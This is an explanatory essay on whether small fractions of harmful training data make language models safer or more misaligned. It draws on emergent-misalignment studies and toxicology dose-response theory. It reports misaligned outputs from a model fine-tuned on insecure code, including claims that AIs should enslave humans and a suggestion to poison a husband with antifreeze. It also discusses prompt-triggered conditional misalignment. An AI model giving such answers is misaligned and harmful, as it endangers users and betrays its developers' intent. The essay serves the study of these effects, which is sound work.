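# Whether low-dose exposure to harmful data protects models or primes misalignment

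## The question and the background it needs

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and it gets its abilities and habits from the text that developers train it on. Some of that text shows behaviour the developers do not want, such as code with security holes, dangerous medical advice, insults, or answers that cheat on a test. Such examples are harmful data, and their amount is the dose. Researchers disagree about what a small dose does.

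Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples for turning a general model into a customer-support assistant, and a search finds that about 200 of them (2%) are bad answers. The developer can remove them, leave them in, or keep them with a label that marks them as wrong. Removal has limits because searching costs money, filters miss things, and reading the data often does not reveal whether it will do damage. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict from a dataset whether training on it would make another model deceive users, flatter them or misbehave in some other specified way. On a test set balanced so that guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5 51.0%, and a purpose-built forecaster 69.7%. When the team deleted the rows its method flagged in a real chat dataset, the resulting models mostly did better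 on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little advantage.

The priming hypothesis is that a small dose of harmful data leaves a model misaligned (acting against what its developer intends) or easier to misalign later. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Bad examples in real training sets are usually diluted with harmless ones, and the paper reports that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for output formatted as a Python string, a cue that resembles the training examples.

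The protection hypothesis holds that a small dose of harmful data leaves a model better aligned, or harder to misalign, than no dose at all. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of it in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They propose mixing false claims into fine-tuning data as "vaccine doses" that make up 5–10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), with each claim marked as false and paired with a correction. They warn that without clear labels, the false claims would harm the model instead of protecting it. Their argument therefore does not support leaving 200 unmarked bad answers in place.

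A small dose may also have no measurable effect, because the other 98% of the examples outweigh it. The developer's best choice depends on which account is right. If small doses prime misalignment, removing the harmful examples is worth some expense. If they do nothing, searching for those examples wastes money, and if they protect the model, removing them takes that protection away.

### How developers train a model

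Large models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous and varied body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised material such as mathematics and code with general text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

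The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family released with the data from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining used 100 billion, and training on long documents used another 50 or 100 billion. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days in total, and post-training took about nine. The same percentage can therefore mean very different amounts of data. Two per cent of the pretraining text would be 118 billion tokens, more than all of midtraining, while 2% of a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples is 120 examples.

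Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Harmful data can enter through either method. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced misaligned models both by supervised fine-tuning on bad advice and by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice.

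Many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original model's weights and train a small add-on beside them. If *W* is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is a small number called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many.

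A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer places before the user's message, for example to set a role or an output format. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The open model Qwen3-235B, examined in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), has 4,096 of them for every token after each of its 94 layers. Those 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations or subtracting it from them. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding it made the ordinary model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from models that were already misaligned suppressed such answers.

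### How researchers score misalignment

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers collect many answers to each question and have a second language model, the judge, score each one. They commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The misalignment rate is the percentage of answers counted as misaligned.

A judge model can score consistently and still disagree with another judge. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly on the same material, and 94% of its scores were identical. Its agreement with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 answers was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Graders also use different definitions of misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader that counted only malicious intent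 or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so their rates are not directly comparable with other teams' rates.

The result of a training run can depend on its random seed, the number that sets arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open model Llama-3.1-70B with two seeds and otherwise identical settings. Training on insecure code clearly increased misalignment with one seed, but with the other the increase was half as large and just missed statistical significance. The results differed between seeds in this way for three of their twelve open models, so any claimed effect of a low dose that rests on a single run calls for caution.

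### The insecure-code experiment

Most of the recent work on the question began with an accidental finding. Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, were studying whether models can describe their own habits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user makes an ordinary coding request and the assistant replies with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example of this kind, in which a user wants a script that fetches data only from approved web addresses, and the assistant checks addresses against a pattern so loose that an attacker could get past it by registering a lookalike address.

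The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the team asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, which prompted them to ask it harmless-sounding questions. It answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband give him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

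Eight free-form questions from that study have become the standard test. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and reported an average alignment score for each question, where 100 means fully aligned. Their comparison model had received the same kind of fine-tuning on secure code.

| Subject of the question | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| A wish that the user will grant | 65.9 | 98.0 |
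| Plans as ruler of the world | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| Three philosophical thoughts | 74.7 | 87.9 |
| Gender roles | 87.9 | 98.3 |
| Making a quick buck | 83.7 | 92.5 |
| Guests for a dinner party | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Feeling bored | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 91.4 | 93.5 |

The gap ranges from 32 points to 2 depending on what one asks. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions and about 6% on a larger set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. GPT-4o without training on the insecure code almost never gave such answers. In the repeat, the rate on the eight questions was 7.5% after insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. The effect is real in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it with every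 seed.

Much of the argument depends on comparing the insecure-code model with one trained on secure code. Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so a comparison with the original model alone would attribute all of the disturbance to the bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original study the effect did not arise after training on secure code, nor when the requests presented the insecure code as educational (a close relative of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour). Costa and Vicente ran the secure-code comparison in four model families. GPT-4o scored 93.2 for alignment before fine-tuning, 95.7 after secure code and 67.7 after insecure code. The contrast was less clear in Qwen3, which fell 32 points after insecure code, from 93.1 to 61.0, but also fell 11 points after secure code. A fair test of a low dose therefore needs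 a zero-dose control, a model trained identically except that matched harmless examples replace the harmful ones.

All 6,000 fine-tuning examples in the original experiment contained insecure code, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only 2% did. A referee raised this when *Nature* was considering *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of the study. The referee noted that in practice only a small fraction of a dataset would be unsafe by mistake, and that the paper had not tested that case. Betley and colleagues conceded that emergent misalignment is unlikely where people curate their data carefully, and said that practical value was not their main aim. In an earlier reply, they had cited mixing experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which misalignment required 75% bad examples for insecure code and 25% for medical advice.

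Those figures make a 2% dose look harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment at 5%. The two findings are compatible, because the misalignment at 5% appeared under prompts that resembled the training data. The rate at a 2% dose can't be calculated from the rate at 100%, because a single measurement doesn't show the shape of the dose-response curve. If the rate were proportional to the dose, 20% at full dose would become 0.4% at a 2% dose, or about three answers in 800.

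### Three meanings of "protects"

People who say that exposure protects a model may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

One claim is that exposure improves a model's behaviour immediately. This matters most to a developer who ships the model straight after fine-tuning, and testing it means comparing the exposed model with a zero-dose control at that point. Raza and colleagues provide evidence of this kind. They fine-tuned four open models on 1,611 labelled false claims and 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. On average, the models rejected 45.8% of unseen false claims before any fine-tuning and 76.0% afterwards. Some of the gain could come from the truthful pairs, because the comparison lacked the proper control, a model trained on those pairs alone.

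Another claim is that exposure makes a model behave better after later alignment training, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on examples of it. The exposure usually happens in pretraining, but the claim has to be tested after post-training, and early differences may not last that long. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI shapes models, the gap between models pretrained on filtered and on unfiltered text largely disappeared after post-training. Both sets of models had also been trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the unfiltered text.

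The claim closest to the medical sense of a vaccine is that the exposed model resists later harmful training. This matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. A challenge test checks the claim by giving the same harmful training to models that received different doses earlier. Research on this kind of resistance includes *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) and earlier methods such as Vaccine and Booster. The names can mislead, because Vaccine works by perturbing the model's internal representations during alignment training. Its success would not show that a few bad examples in ordinary data produce the same resistance.

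A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might answer all eight standard questions well but become misaligned after a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning. Or it might look worse than its control right after pretraining but better after post-training. Priming can likewise mean that a model is already misaligned or only that it is easier to misalign, and the two would show up at different times and under different tests.

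## Threshold, linear and hormetic curves in toxicology

One measurement at a high dose does not establish the effect of a low dose. Toxicologists test chemicals on small groups of animals at doses far above those people encounter, because realistic doses would rarely produce a visible effect in so few animals. They then estimate the risk at lower doses by assuming a shape for the dose-response curve, which relates the dose to how often the harm occurs. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, called such an estimate as arbitrary as the assumption behind it.

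### Four shapes that agree at high doses

Suppose 10% of rats develop a tumour without exposure to a chemical, and 50% do when they eat 100 mg of it a day. Let *d* be the daily dose in milligrams and *R* the percentage of rats with a tumour. At least four kinds of curve fit both data points.

In the threshold model, doses up to *T* have no effect, so the rate is *R* = 10 up to *T* and *R* = 10 + *k*(*d* − *T*) above it. In the linear no-threshold model, *R* = 10 + *bd*, so every milligram, including the first, adds the same risk. A supralinear curve is steepest at the start, so a milligram does more harm at a low dose than at a high one. One example is *R* = 10 + *cd*^*p*, with *p* between 0 and 1. A hormetic curve dips before it rises, as in *R* = 10 + *bd* − *ad* × e^(−*d*/*s*), where the subtracted term is a protective effect that fades at high doses.

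The table gives tumour rates in per cent for *T* = 10, *k* = 0.444, *b* = 0.4, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.8, *a* = 1 and *s* = 10.

| Daily dose | Threshold | Linear no-threshold | Supralinear | Hormetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 mg | 10.0 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 mg | 10.0 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 mg | 10.0 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 50 mg | 27.8 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 29.7 |
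| 100 mg | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

The hormetic curve bottoms out at 8.9% near 4 mg, is back at 10% by about 9 mg, and then merges with the straight line. Toxicologists call such a curve J-shaped if high doses end up far worse than zero, and U-shaped if the two arms reach similar heights. (Whether real poisons behave this way is in dispute.)

At 100 mg the four curves are practically identical. At 50 mg they predict between 14 and 16 tumours in a group of 50 rats, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by three in either direction, so no experiment of ordinary size could distinguish them there. At 5 mg, however, the threshold curve predicts no effect, the linear curve two extra tumours per hundred rats, the supralinear curve nearly four extra, and the hormetic curve one fewer.

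Testing 5 mg directly is possible but expensive. An experimenter needs about 3,800 rats in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 12% rate from a 10% rate at the usual significance level, and about 13,000 to distinguish the hormetic 9% from 10%. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* points out that a fitted curve may show no sign of a threshold even though its confidence interval includes one.

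### What a study with no visible effect can show

Regulators long dealt with low doses by looking for one that caused no apparent harm. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose with no evidence of an adverse effect. The next dose up, where a significant adverse effect appears, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, warns that the NOAEL depends on which doses the experimenters chose and on the study's statistical power.

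In the linear no-threshold column, every dose does harm. Even if each group shows exactly the expected number of tumours, the NOAEL depends on how many rats the experimenter used.

| Rats per group | Lowest dose with a significant effect | NOAEL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 100 mg |
| 50 | 50 mg | 10 mg |
| 1,000 | 10 mg | 5 mg |
| 5,000 | 5 mg | 1 mg |

If five of ten rats develop tumours at 100 mg and one of ten does in the control group, the difference is not statistically significant, so 100 mg would count as the NOAEL even though half the animals at that dose had tumours. Effects at the NOAEL are smaller in real studies, but More and colleagues report that the estimated effect still averages close to 10% for outcomes that an animal either has or lacks. The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* adds that the NOAEL method discourages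 good research, because a company that runs a smaller study tends to get a higher NOAEL.

When a study records no events at all, a short calculation gives the largest rate that it leaves open. Let *p* be the true chance of an event in each trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

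For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators expect companies to use it when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A proportional curve predicts a misalignment rate of 0.4% for a 2% share of insecure code. If a team samples 100 answers and finds none misaligned, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3%, which does not rule out the linear prediction. If the true rate were 0.4%, the team would still find no misaligned answers about two times in three. With 800 answers and none misaligned, the bound falls to 0.375%, just low enough to exclude 0.4%.

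That bound covers only the model and the questions that the team sampled, not a second training run with another seed, which can give quite different results. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection methods were. For a language model, that means asking which prompts the team used and what its judge counted as misaligned.

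The benchmark dose avoids some of the NOAEL's faults. The analyst chooses a small but meaningful change in the outcome, fits a curve to the data from all the doses, and reads off the dose that produces that change. The lower end of that dose's uncertainty interval is the starting point for setting limits. A small study widens the interval and so gives a lower, more cautious starting point, whereas it makes the NOAEL more lenient.

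For a rise of 10 percentage points over background, the four rat curves give benchmark doses of 18 mg (supralinear), 25 mg (linear), 29 mg (hormetic) and 32.5 mg (threshold). These differ by less than a factor of two, so the choice of curve matters little. For a rise of 1 point, the doses range from 1 mg to about 12 mg. The benchmark dose therefore summarizes the range with data well, but it can't determine the curve's shape below that range.

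More and colleagues recommend averaging over a default set of models, each of which either rises or falls across the whole dose range. An analyst who fits only those models cannot find a hormetic dip, even in data that contain one, and so would miss the low-dose benefit that the protection hypothesis predicts.

### The additivity-to-background argument

Experiments rarely reach low enough doses, so much of the debate relies on theory. Crump and colleagues, writing about cancer, made the most influential theoretical case for a straight line at low doses. Their argument has four premises.

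1. Some process already causes the harm in the absence of the agent. About one American in five developed cancer at the time.
2. The agent works through that same process, at least in part. It speeds up steps that were happening anyway.
3. The agent's contribution adds to what is already there. If the existing causes amount to a dose *D*₀, the effective dose becomes *D* = *D*₀ + *βd*, where *β* converts the agent into the same units.
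4. The harm *H*(*D*) changes smoothly with the effective dose and is rising at *D*₀, which means that its slope there, *H*′(*D*₀), is above zero.

The conclusion follows from a general fact about smooth curves, which look straight when one examines a short enough stretch. Writing *I*₁ for cancers from unrelated causes, the total incidence at a small dose is

*I*(*d*) = *I*₁ + *H*(*D*₀ + *βd*) ≈ *I*₁ + *H*(*D*₀) + *βH*′(*D*₀)*d*.

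The last term is proportional to *d*, and all the others are constant. Any sharp bends elsewhere in the curve don't affect the result, because a small extra dose covers only the part next to *D*₀.

Suppose that harm grows with the square of the effective dose, *H* = 0.1*D*² per cent, and that *β* = 1. Without any background, a dose of 1 harms 0.1% of animals and a dose of 0.1 harms 0.001%, so a tenfold cut in the dose cuts the risk a hundredfold. A background of *D*₀ = 10 harms 10% of animals by itself. Adding a dose of 1 raises the rate to 12.1%, and adding a dose of 0.1 raises it to 10.2%. The same tenfold cut now reduces the extra risk from 2.1 percentage points to 0.2, roughly in proportion to the dose. At a dose of 1, the extra risk is 21 times what it was without the background.

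Crump and colleagues also calculated how closely the dose-response curve follows a straight line in models where a cell must undergo several changes before it becomes cancerous. At a dose that doubles the background rate, the rate in these models is at most 1.18 times the straight-line prediction, however many changes the cell needs. At a dose that raises the background rate by a tenth, it is at most 1.004 times the prediction.

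Drawing a line down from a high experimental dose is less accurate. If that dose adds *p* times the background rate, the line can overstate the extra risk at low doses by a factor of up to *p*/ln(1 + *p*). The factor is about 2.5 when the total rate is five times the background (*p* = 4) and almost 22 when it is 101 times the background (*p* = 100). Crump and colleagues therefore named an extremely small background as the only case in which the straight line might be misleading.

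This exception could matter for language models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat of the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 37 times as often after insecure code as after secure code. If the cancer formula held for fine-tuning, which nobody has shown, a straight line between those two rates could overstate the risk from a small dose about tenfold.

Crump and colleagues called the practical consequences for food safety bleak. They imagined an unusually good experiment showing that a substance making up 10% of the animals' diet adds less than one percentage point to their cancer risk. To guarantee by linear extrapolation that the risk was below one in 100 million, a regulator would still have to keep the substance below 100 parts per billion. Even a clean result at an enormous dose therefore gives very little assurance when the acceptable risk is that small.

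Crump and colleagues limited their case to agents that make an irreversible change in a single cell, which the cell passes on when it divides. The case may or may not apply to agents that act on whole tissues, or indirectly through something like gut bacteria. The models also assume that the dose doesn't affect how long an altered cell takes to become a detectable tumour, and they admitted that this assumption was weak.

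### Repair

The fullest reply is *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2011). They accept that additivity is plausible for chemicals that damage DNA, because a mutation either happens or doesn't, and one mutated cell can multiply into a tumour. But they object to extending the argument to other diseases, in which an organ or a control system fails as a whole, not because of a change in a single molecule or cell.

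Much of their case concerns the step from *D*₀ to *D*₀ + *βd*. Living bodies regulate their internal state, remove toxins and repair damage. If these defences fully absorb a small disturbance, the effective dose stays at *D*₀ until the agent exceeds their capacity. In the squared example, defences that cancel the first 2 units of the agent would leave the rate at exactly 10% after a dose of 1. The agent would have a threshold, even though the background process would be the same and the curve *H* would still slope upwards at *D*₀. Rhomberg and colleagues call the general argument circular because assuming that the smallest dose shifts the underlying process already assumes that there is no threshold. They compare it to believing that a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause a stomach haemorrhage.

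A defender of the linear model can answer that some people's defences have already failed, which is why the disease has a background rate, and that others' must be close to failing. Rhomberg and colleagues reply that doctors do not find a continuous gradation from healthy people to sick ones. They add that if many people's defences were about to fail, one small exposure should cause diseases that in practice follow only long and heavy exposure. These observations are stronger evidence against a large effect at low doses than against a small one, because everyday experience would not reveal one extra case in 100,000 people.

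Studies of human populations have mostly favoured a straight line with no threshold. White, Cote and colleagues (2008), in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, describe a meeting of 17 experts who reviewed research on radiation, second-hand smoke, lead, ozone and airborne particles. Those studies had generally not found thresholds, for cancer or for other harms. Almost all of the experts preferred a straight line as the default, while a small minority had reservations because some damage can be reversed or repaired. Rhomberg and colleagues attribute the missing thresholds to poor measurement of exposure. When a study estimates everyone's exposure from one air monitor, some people in the "low" group actually received a high dose. Their illnesses make low doses look harmful, which makes a sharp bend in the true curve look like a gentle slope.

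Fine-tuning may or may not involve anything like repair. In a dataset with 2% bad answers, the harmless 98% might counteract the weight changes from each bad example, or they might correct only the behaviour they exercise. The theory doesn't determine which happens, so experiments are needed to find the shape of the curve at low doses.

### Individual and population thresholds

The two sides disagree less about individuals than it seems. A population can have no threshold even though each of its members has one. Suppose 1,000 people each stay well up to a personal limit and fall ill above it, and the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 mg. A dose of 1 mg makes about 10 people ill, 5 mg about 50, and 50 mg about 500. The population's curve is a straight line from zero, although each individual's response is a step. If nobody's limit were below 5 mg, the population would have a threshold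 at 5 mg.

The spread of the limits therefore determines the low-dose curve. White and colleagues argue that variation between people, existing disease and other exposures smooth and straighten the population's response. *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses* (Burke, Dominici and colleagues, 2009) defended that emphasis on population factors when Rhomberg challenged the workshop's report. Rhomberg and colleagues agree that variation widens the curve but deny that it straightens it. They say differences in sensitivity usually multiply, so someone who absorbs three times as much of a chemical, and whose metabolism makes it five times as harmful, is fifteen times as sensitive. Many such factors together produce a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has very few people near zero.

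The difference is large at low doses. If limits are lognormally distributed with a median of 50 mg, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three, half the people fall ill at 50 mg, the same as with the even spread. At 5 mg, 1.8% fall ill, compared with 5% under the even spread. At 1 mg, about 0.02% do, compared with 1%.

The lognormal calculation, however, assumes that everyone starts with some tolerance left. The additivity-to-background argument starts from people who have none, because they are ill even without the agent. If tolerance varies continuously between these people and the healthy, some people have almost none left, and the curve starts with a positive slope. If there is a gap between the sick and the healthy, the slope may start at zero. The dispute therefore depends on how many people are on the verge of illness without the agent, and high-dose experiments provide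 almost no information about that number.

Even if risk were proven to rise from the very lowest doses, that would not justify drawing a straight line from the high-dose data down to the origin. Rhomberg and colleagues stress this, and they note that the National Research Council, whose 2009 report they were criticising, made the same point. The curve could rise very gently at first and steeply later, so a regulator who knew only that the lowest doses carry some risk would not know how much.

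For a language model, the members of the population could be test questions. Each question might have its own dose at which the model's usual answer turns bad, so the average rate of bad answers over many questions could rise smoothly from the smallest dose. With only eight questions, the average might stay flat and then jump, which a reader could mistake for a threshold in the model itself. Training runs with different random seeds could also form a population, in which a low dose leaves most runs unaffected but causes bad answers in a few.

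### Why the endpoint matters

A dose-response curve describes one outcome, or endpoint, and the same chemical can have different curves for different endpoints. A volume from the National Academies Press describes the carcinogen 2-AAF, which damages DNA and, at high doses, also makes cells in the bladders of female mice multiply faster. The two effects reinforce each other, so the curve for bladder cancer bends upwards at high doses. At lower doses, only the DNA damage occurs, and the curve is expected to be linear. Because the chemical doesn't speed up cell division in every organ it affects, the bend in the bladder curve can't be used to predict liver cancer in the same mice.

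More and colleagues ask risk assessors to calculate a separate benchmark dose for each relevant endpoint. A simple approach is to base the limit on the endpoint with the lowest bound, though More and colleagues also allow expert judgement about which effects matter.

The same caution applies to a threshold measured on the eight standard questions. Ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the harmful data may have separate curves, which would explain why Wang and colleagues needed far more insecure code to see misalignment than Dubiński and colleagues did. Resistance to later harmful training would have its own curve.

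## The dispute over whether low doses of poisons do good

Toxicologists have argued for more than a century over whether real poisons produce the dip in the hormetic curve. *Hormesis: induction by Aloe vera extracts and individual constituents* (2026) traces the idea to experiments in the late 1880s, in which the German scientist Hugo Schulz found that many toxic substances stimulated yeast metabolism at low concentrations. The idea's best-known modern defender is Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. If Calabrese is right, a little poison is often better than none. The protection hypothesis is the same claim applied to harmful data.

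### Calabrese and Baldwin's count

Calabrese and Linda Baldwin tried to measure how common hormesis is. For *The Frequency of U-Shaped Dose Responses in the Toxicological Literature* (2001), they screened 20,285 articles for experiments that could have revealed a dip. An experiment qualified if it had a clear NOAEL (the highest dose with no evident harm), at least two doses below it, and an outcome that could move in either direction. Only 195 articles, about 1%, had one. These articles yielded 668 dose-response relationships, of which 245 (37%) met the criteria for hormesis.

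*The Hormetic Dose-Response Model Is More Common than the Threshold Model in Toxicology* (2003) tested the threshold model directly. If a poison has no effect below its threshold, low-dose groups should score above the control group about as often as below it. Among nearly 1,800 doses below the NOAEL, 1,171 produced responses above the control value and 464 produced responses below it, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The average response was 115% of the control value.

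At the best dose, a hormetic agent typically raises the outcome by 30–60%, according to *The chemoprotective hormetic effects of rosmarinic acid* (2024). The helpful doses usually span a 10- to 20-fold range just below the toxic threshold, so a weedkiller that starts to stunt plants at 100 mg per litre would help them from about 5 or 10 mg per litre up to just under 100.

The main proposed explanation is overcompensation. A small dose damages the organism, and the repair overshoots. A large dose does more damage than the organism can repair. Suppose a little weedkiller cuts a seedling's growth to 90% of normal on the first day, but by the end of the week the seedling is growing at 115%. Measuring growth only on the first day would show harm, and measuring it only at the end of the week would show a benefit, so evidence for overcompensation has to include measurements at several times.

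### Selection and chance

The 37% figure depends on the denominator. The 245 hormetic curves came from 86 articles, or 0.4% of those that Calabrese and Baldwin screened. Mushak (2009), in *Ad hoc and Fast Forward*, objected to the criteria and put the frequency at 11%. Calabrese (2010), in *Hormesis: Calabrese Responds*, answered that Mushak had divided by the wrong number. Neither 0.4% nor 37% measures how often hormesis occurs in nature. Most articles test too few low doses to show a dip, so 0.4% is too low. But researchers who test many low doses may have had a reason to expect an effect, which could make 37% too high.

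The statistician Kenny Crump questioned the statistical evidence in *Evaluating the Evidence for Hormesis* (2001), as did Kirk Kitchin and Wanzer Drane in *A Critique of the Use of Hormesis in Risk Assessment* (2005). Kitchin and Drane complained that researchers usually identified the dips after seeing the data and rarely repeated the experiments, so an unknown share of the dips could be flukes.

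Calabrese and Baldwin answered that flukes should go in both directions, yet among 1,089 doses below the NOAEL they had counted 213 in the hormetic direction and only 7 in the opposite one. But the definition of the NOAEL explains some of that imbalance. A dose that causes significant harm normally lies above the NOAEL, so few such doses could have been counted.

The ratio of 2.5 to 1 is harder to dismiss, because it includes differences too small to be significant. A subtler bias may still contribute to it. Suppose untreated seedlings grow to 100 mm on average, but the control group happens to average only 94. Every low-dose group will then tend to look stimulated. The high-dose groups will also look less stunted, which raises the NOAEL and leaves more doses below it. Admitting only experiments with two or more doses below the NOAEL therefore favours those whose control groups grew poorly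 by chance. This probably doesn't account for the whole 15% average rise, but it is a reason why a count of published curves can't replace a new experiment.

Mushak's broader complaint was that hormesis researchers should have designed experiments to test the idea instead of searching databases. In *Hormesis Is Biology, Not Religion*, Cook and Calabrese (2006) cited a US National Cancer Institute database, built to screen potential cancer drugs, in which responses to low doses fitted the hormetic model better than the threshold model. The tests had not been assembled to look for low-dose benefits, which partly addresses the objection about selection. But they measured growth in yeast, which is weak evidence that a low dose of a poison would make a person healthier.

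Industry money has complicated the dispute. *Hormesis: a fundamental concept in biology* (2014), an article by Calabrese, recounts that the chemical and electricity industries had failed to overturn the linear model with the threshold model, because a study with only a few doses could hardly distinguish the two. They saw a better chance with hormesis, which predicts a change in the opposite direction. Hormesis is indeed easier to distinguish from the linear model: with the rat curves in the previous section, an experiment at 5 mg needs less than half as many animals to do so as it would for a threshold. *The Hormesis Concept* (2023) notes that a few scientists have written an overwhelming share of the literature, some of them with financial support from polluting industries. This makes replication by other groups more valuable, though it doesn't mean the data are wrong.

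### Better on one measure, worse on another

A real dip may not be a benefit, because Calabrese defines hormesis as low-dose stimulation and high-dose inhibition, and stimulation can be harmful. Faster cell division may help a seedling grow, for example, but it can do the same for a tumour. In *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (2005), Kristina Thayer and colleagues objected to the assumption that such responses are generally adaptive, and to the use of the term "hormesis" where the mechanism was unknown.

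A low dose can help one organ and harm another. Suppose 5 mg of a chemical cuts the share of rats with bladder tumours from 10% to 9% but raises the share with liver tumours from 4% to 6%. A researcher who examined only bladders would report a benefit, although the rats had more tumours in total. *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships* (2007), also by Mushak, concludes that a dip in one measure of harm is unlikely to help much in setting limits on poisons that damage several organs in different ways.

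Thayer and colleagues added that people differ in susceptibility and are exposed to many chemicals at once. A hypothetical dose might lower the risk of an illness from 10% to 9% for most people but raise it to 25% for a sensitive 5% of the population. The average risk would fall to 9.8%, so the dose would look protective even though the sensitive group became two and a half times as likely to fall ill.

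Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, replied that hormesis describes the shape of a dose-response curve, and that whether its effects are good or bad depends on the context. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2006), in *Hormesis: A New Religion?*, answered that Cook and Calabrese did not keep to this neutral definition. Cook and Calabrese also wanted regulators to take hormesis into account, which by their own estimate would raise the cancer risk values about 100- to 200-fold. Thayer and colleagues have the stronger argument. If hormesis is defined only by the shape of the curve, finding it does not justify relaxing an exposure limit. Relaxing a limit would require evidence of a net benefit across outcomes and groups of people.

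### When the low dose is the worst one

Dose-response curves also change direction for reasons unrelated to adaptation. *Network Pharmacology-Guided Phytochemical Polypharmacology* (2026) lists several from laboratory work on plant compounds, including molecules that clump together at high concentrations and chemicals that interfere with the measurement. By the review's criteria, a response counts as hormetic only if the two-phase curve is reproducible, the low-dose part fits an adaptive process, and controls rule out general toxicity and artefacts. Cook and Calabrese agree that hormesis is only one kind of non-monotonic curve. The disagreement is over how much evidence of a mechanism researchers need before calling a response hormetic.

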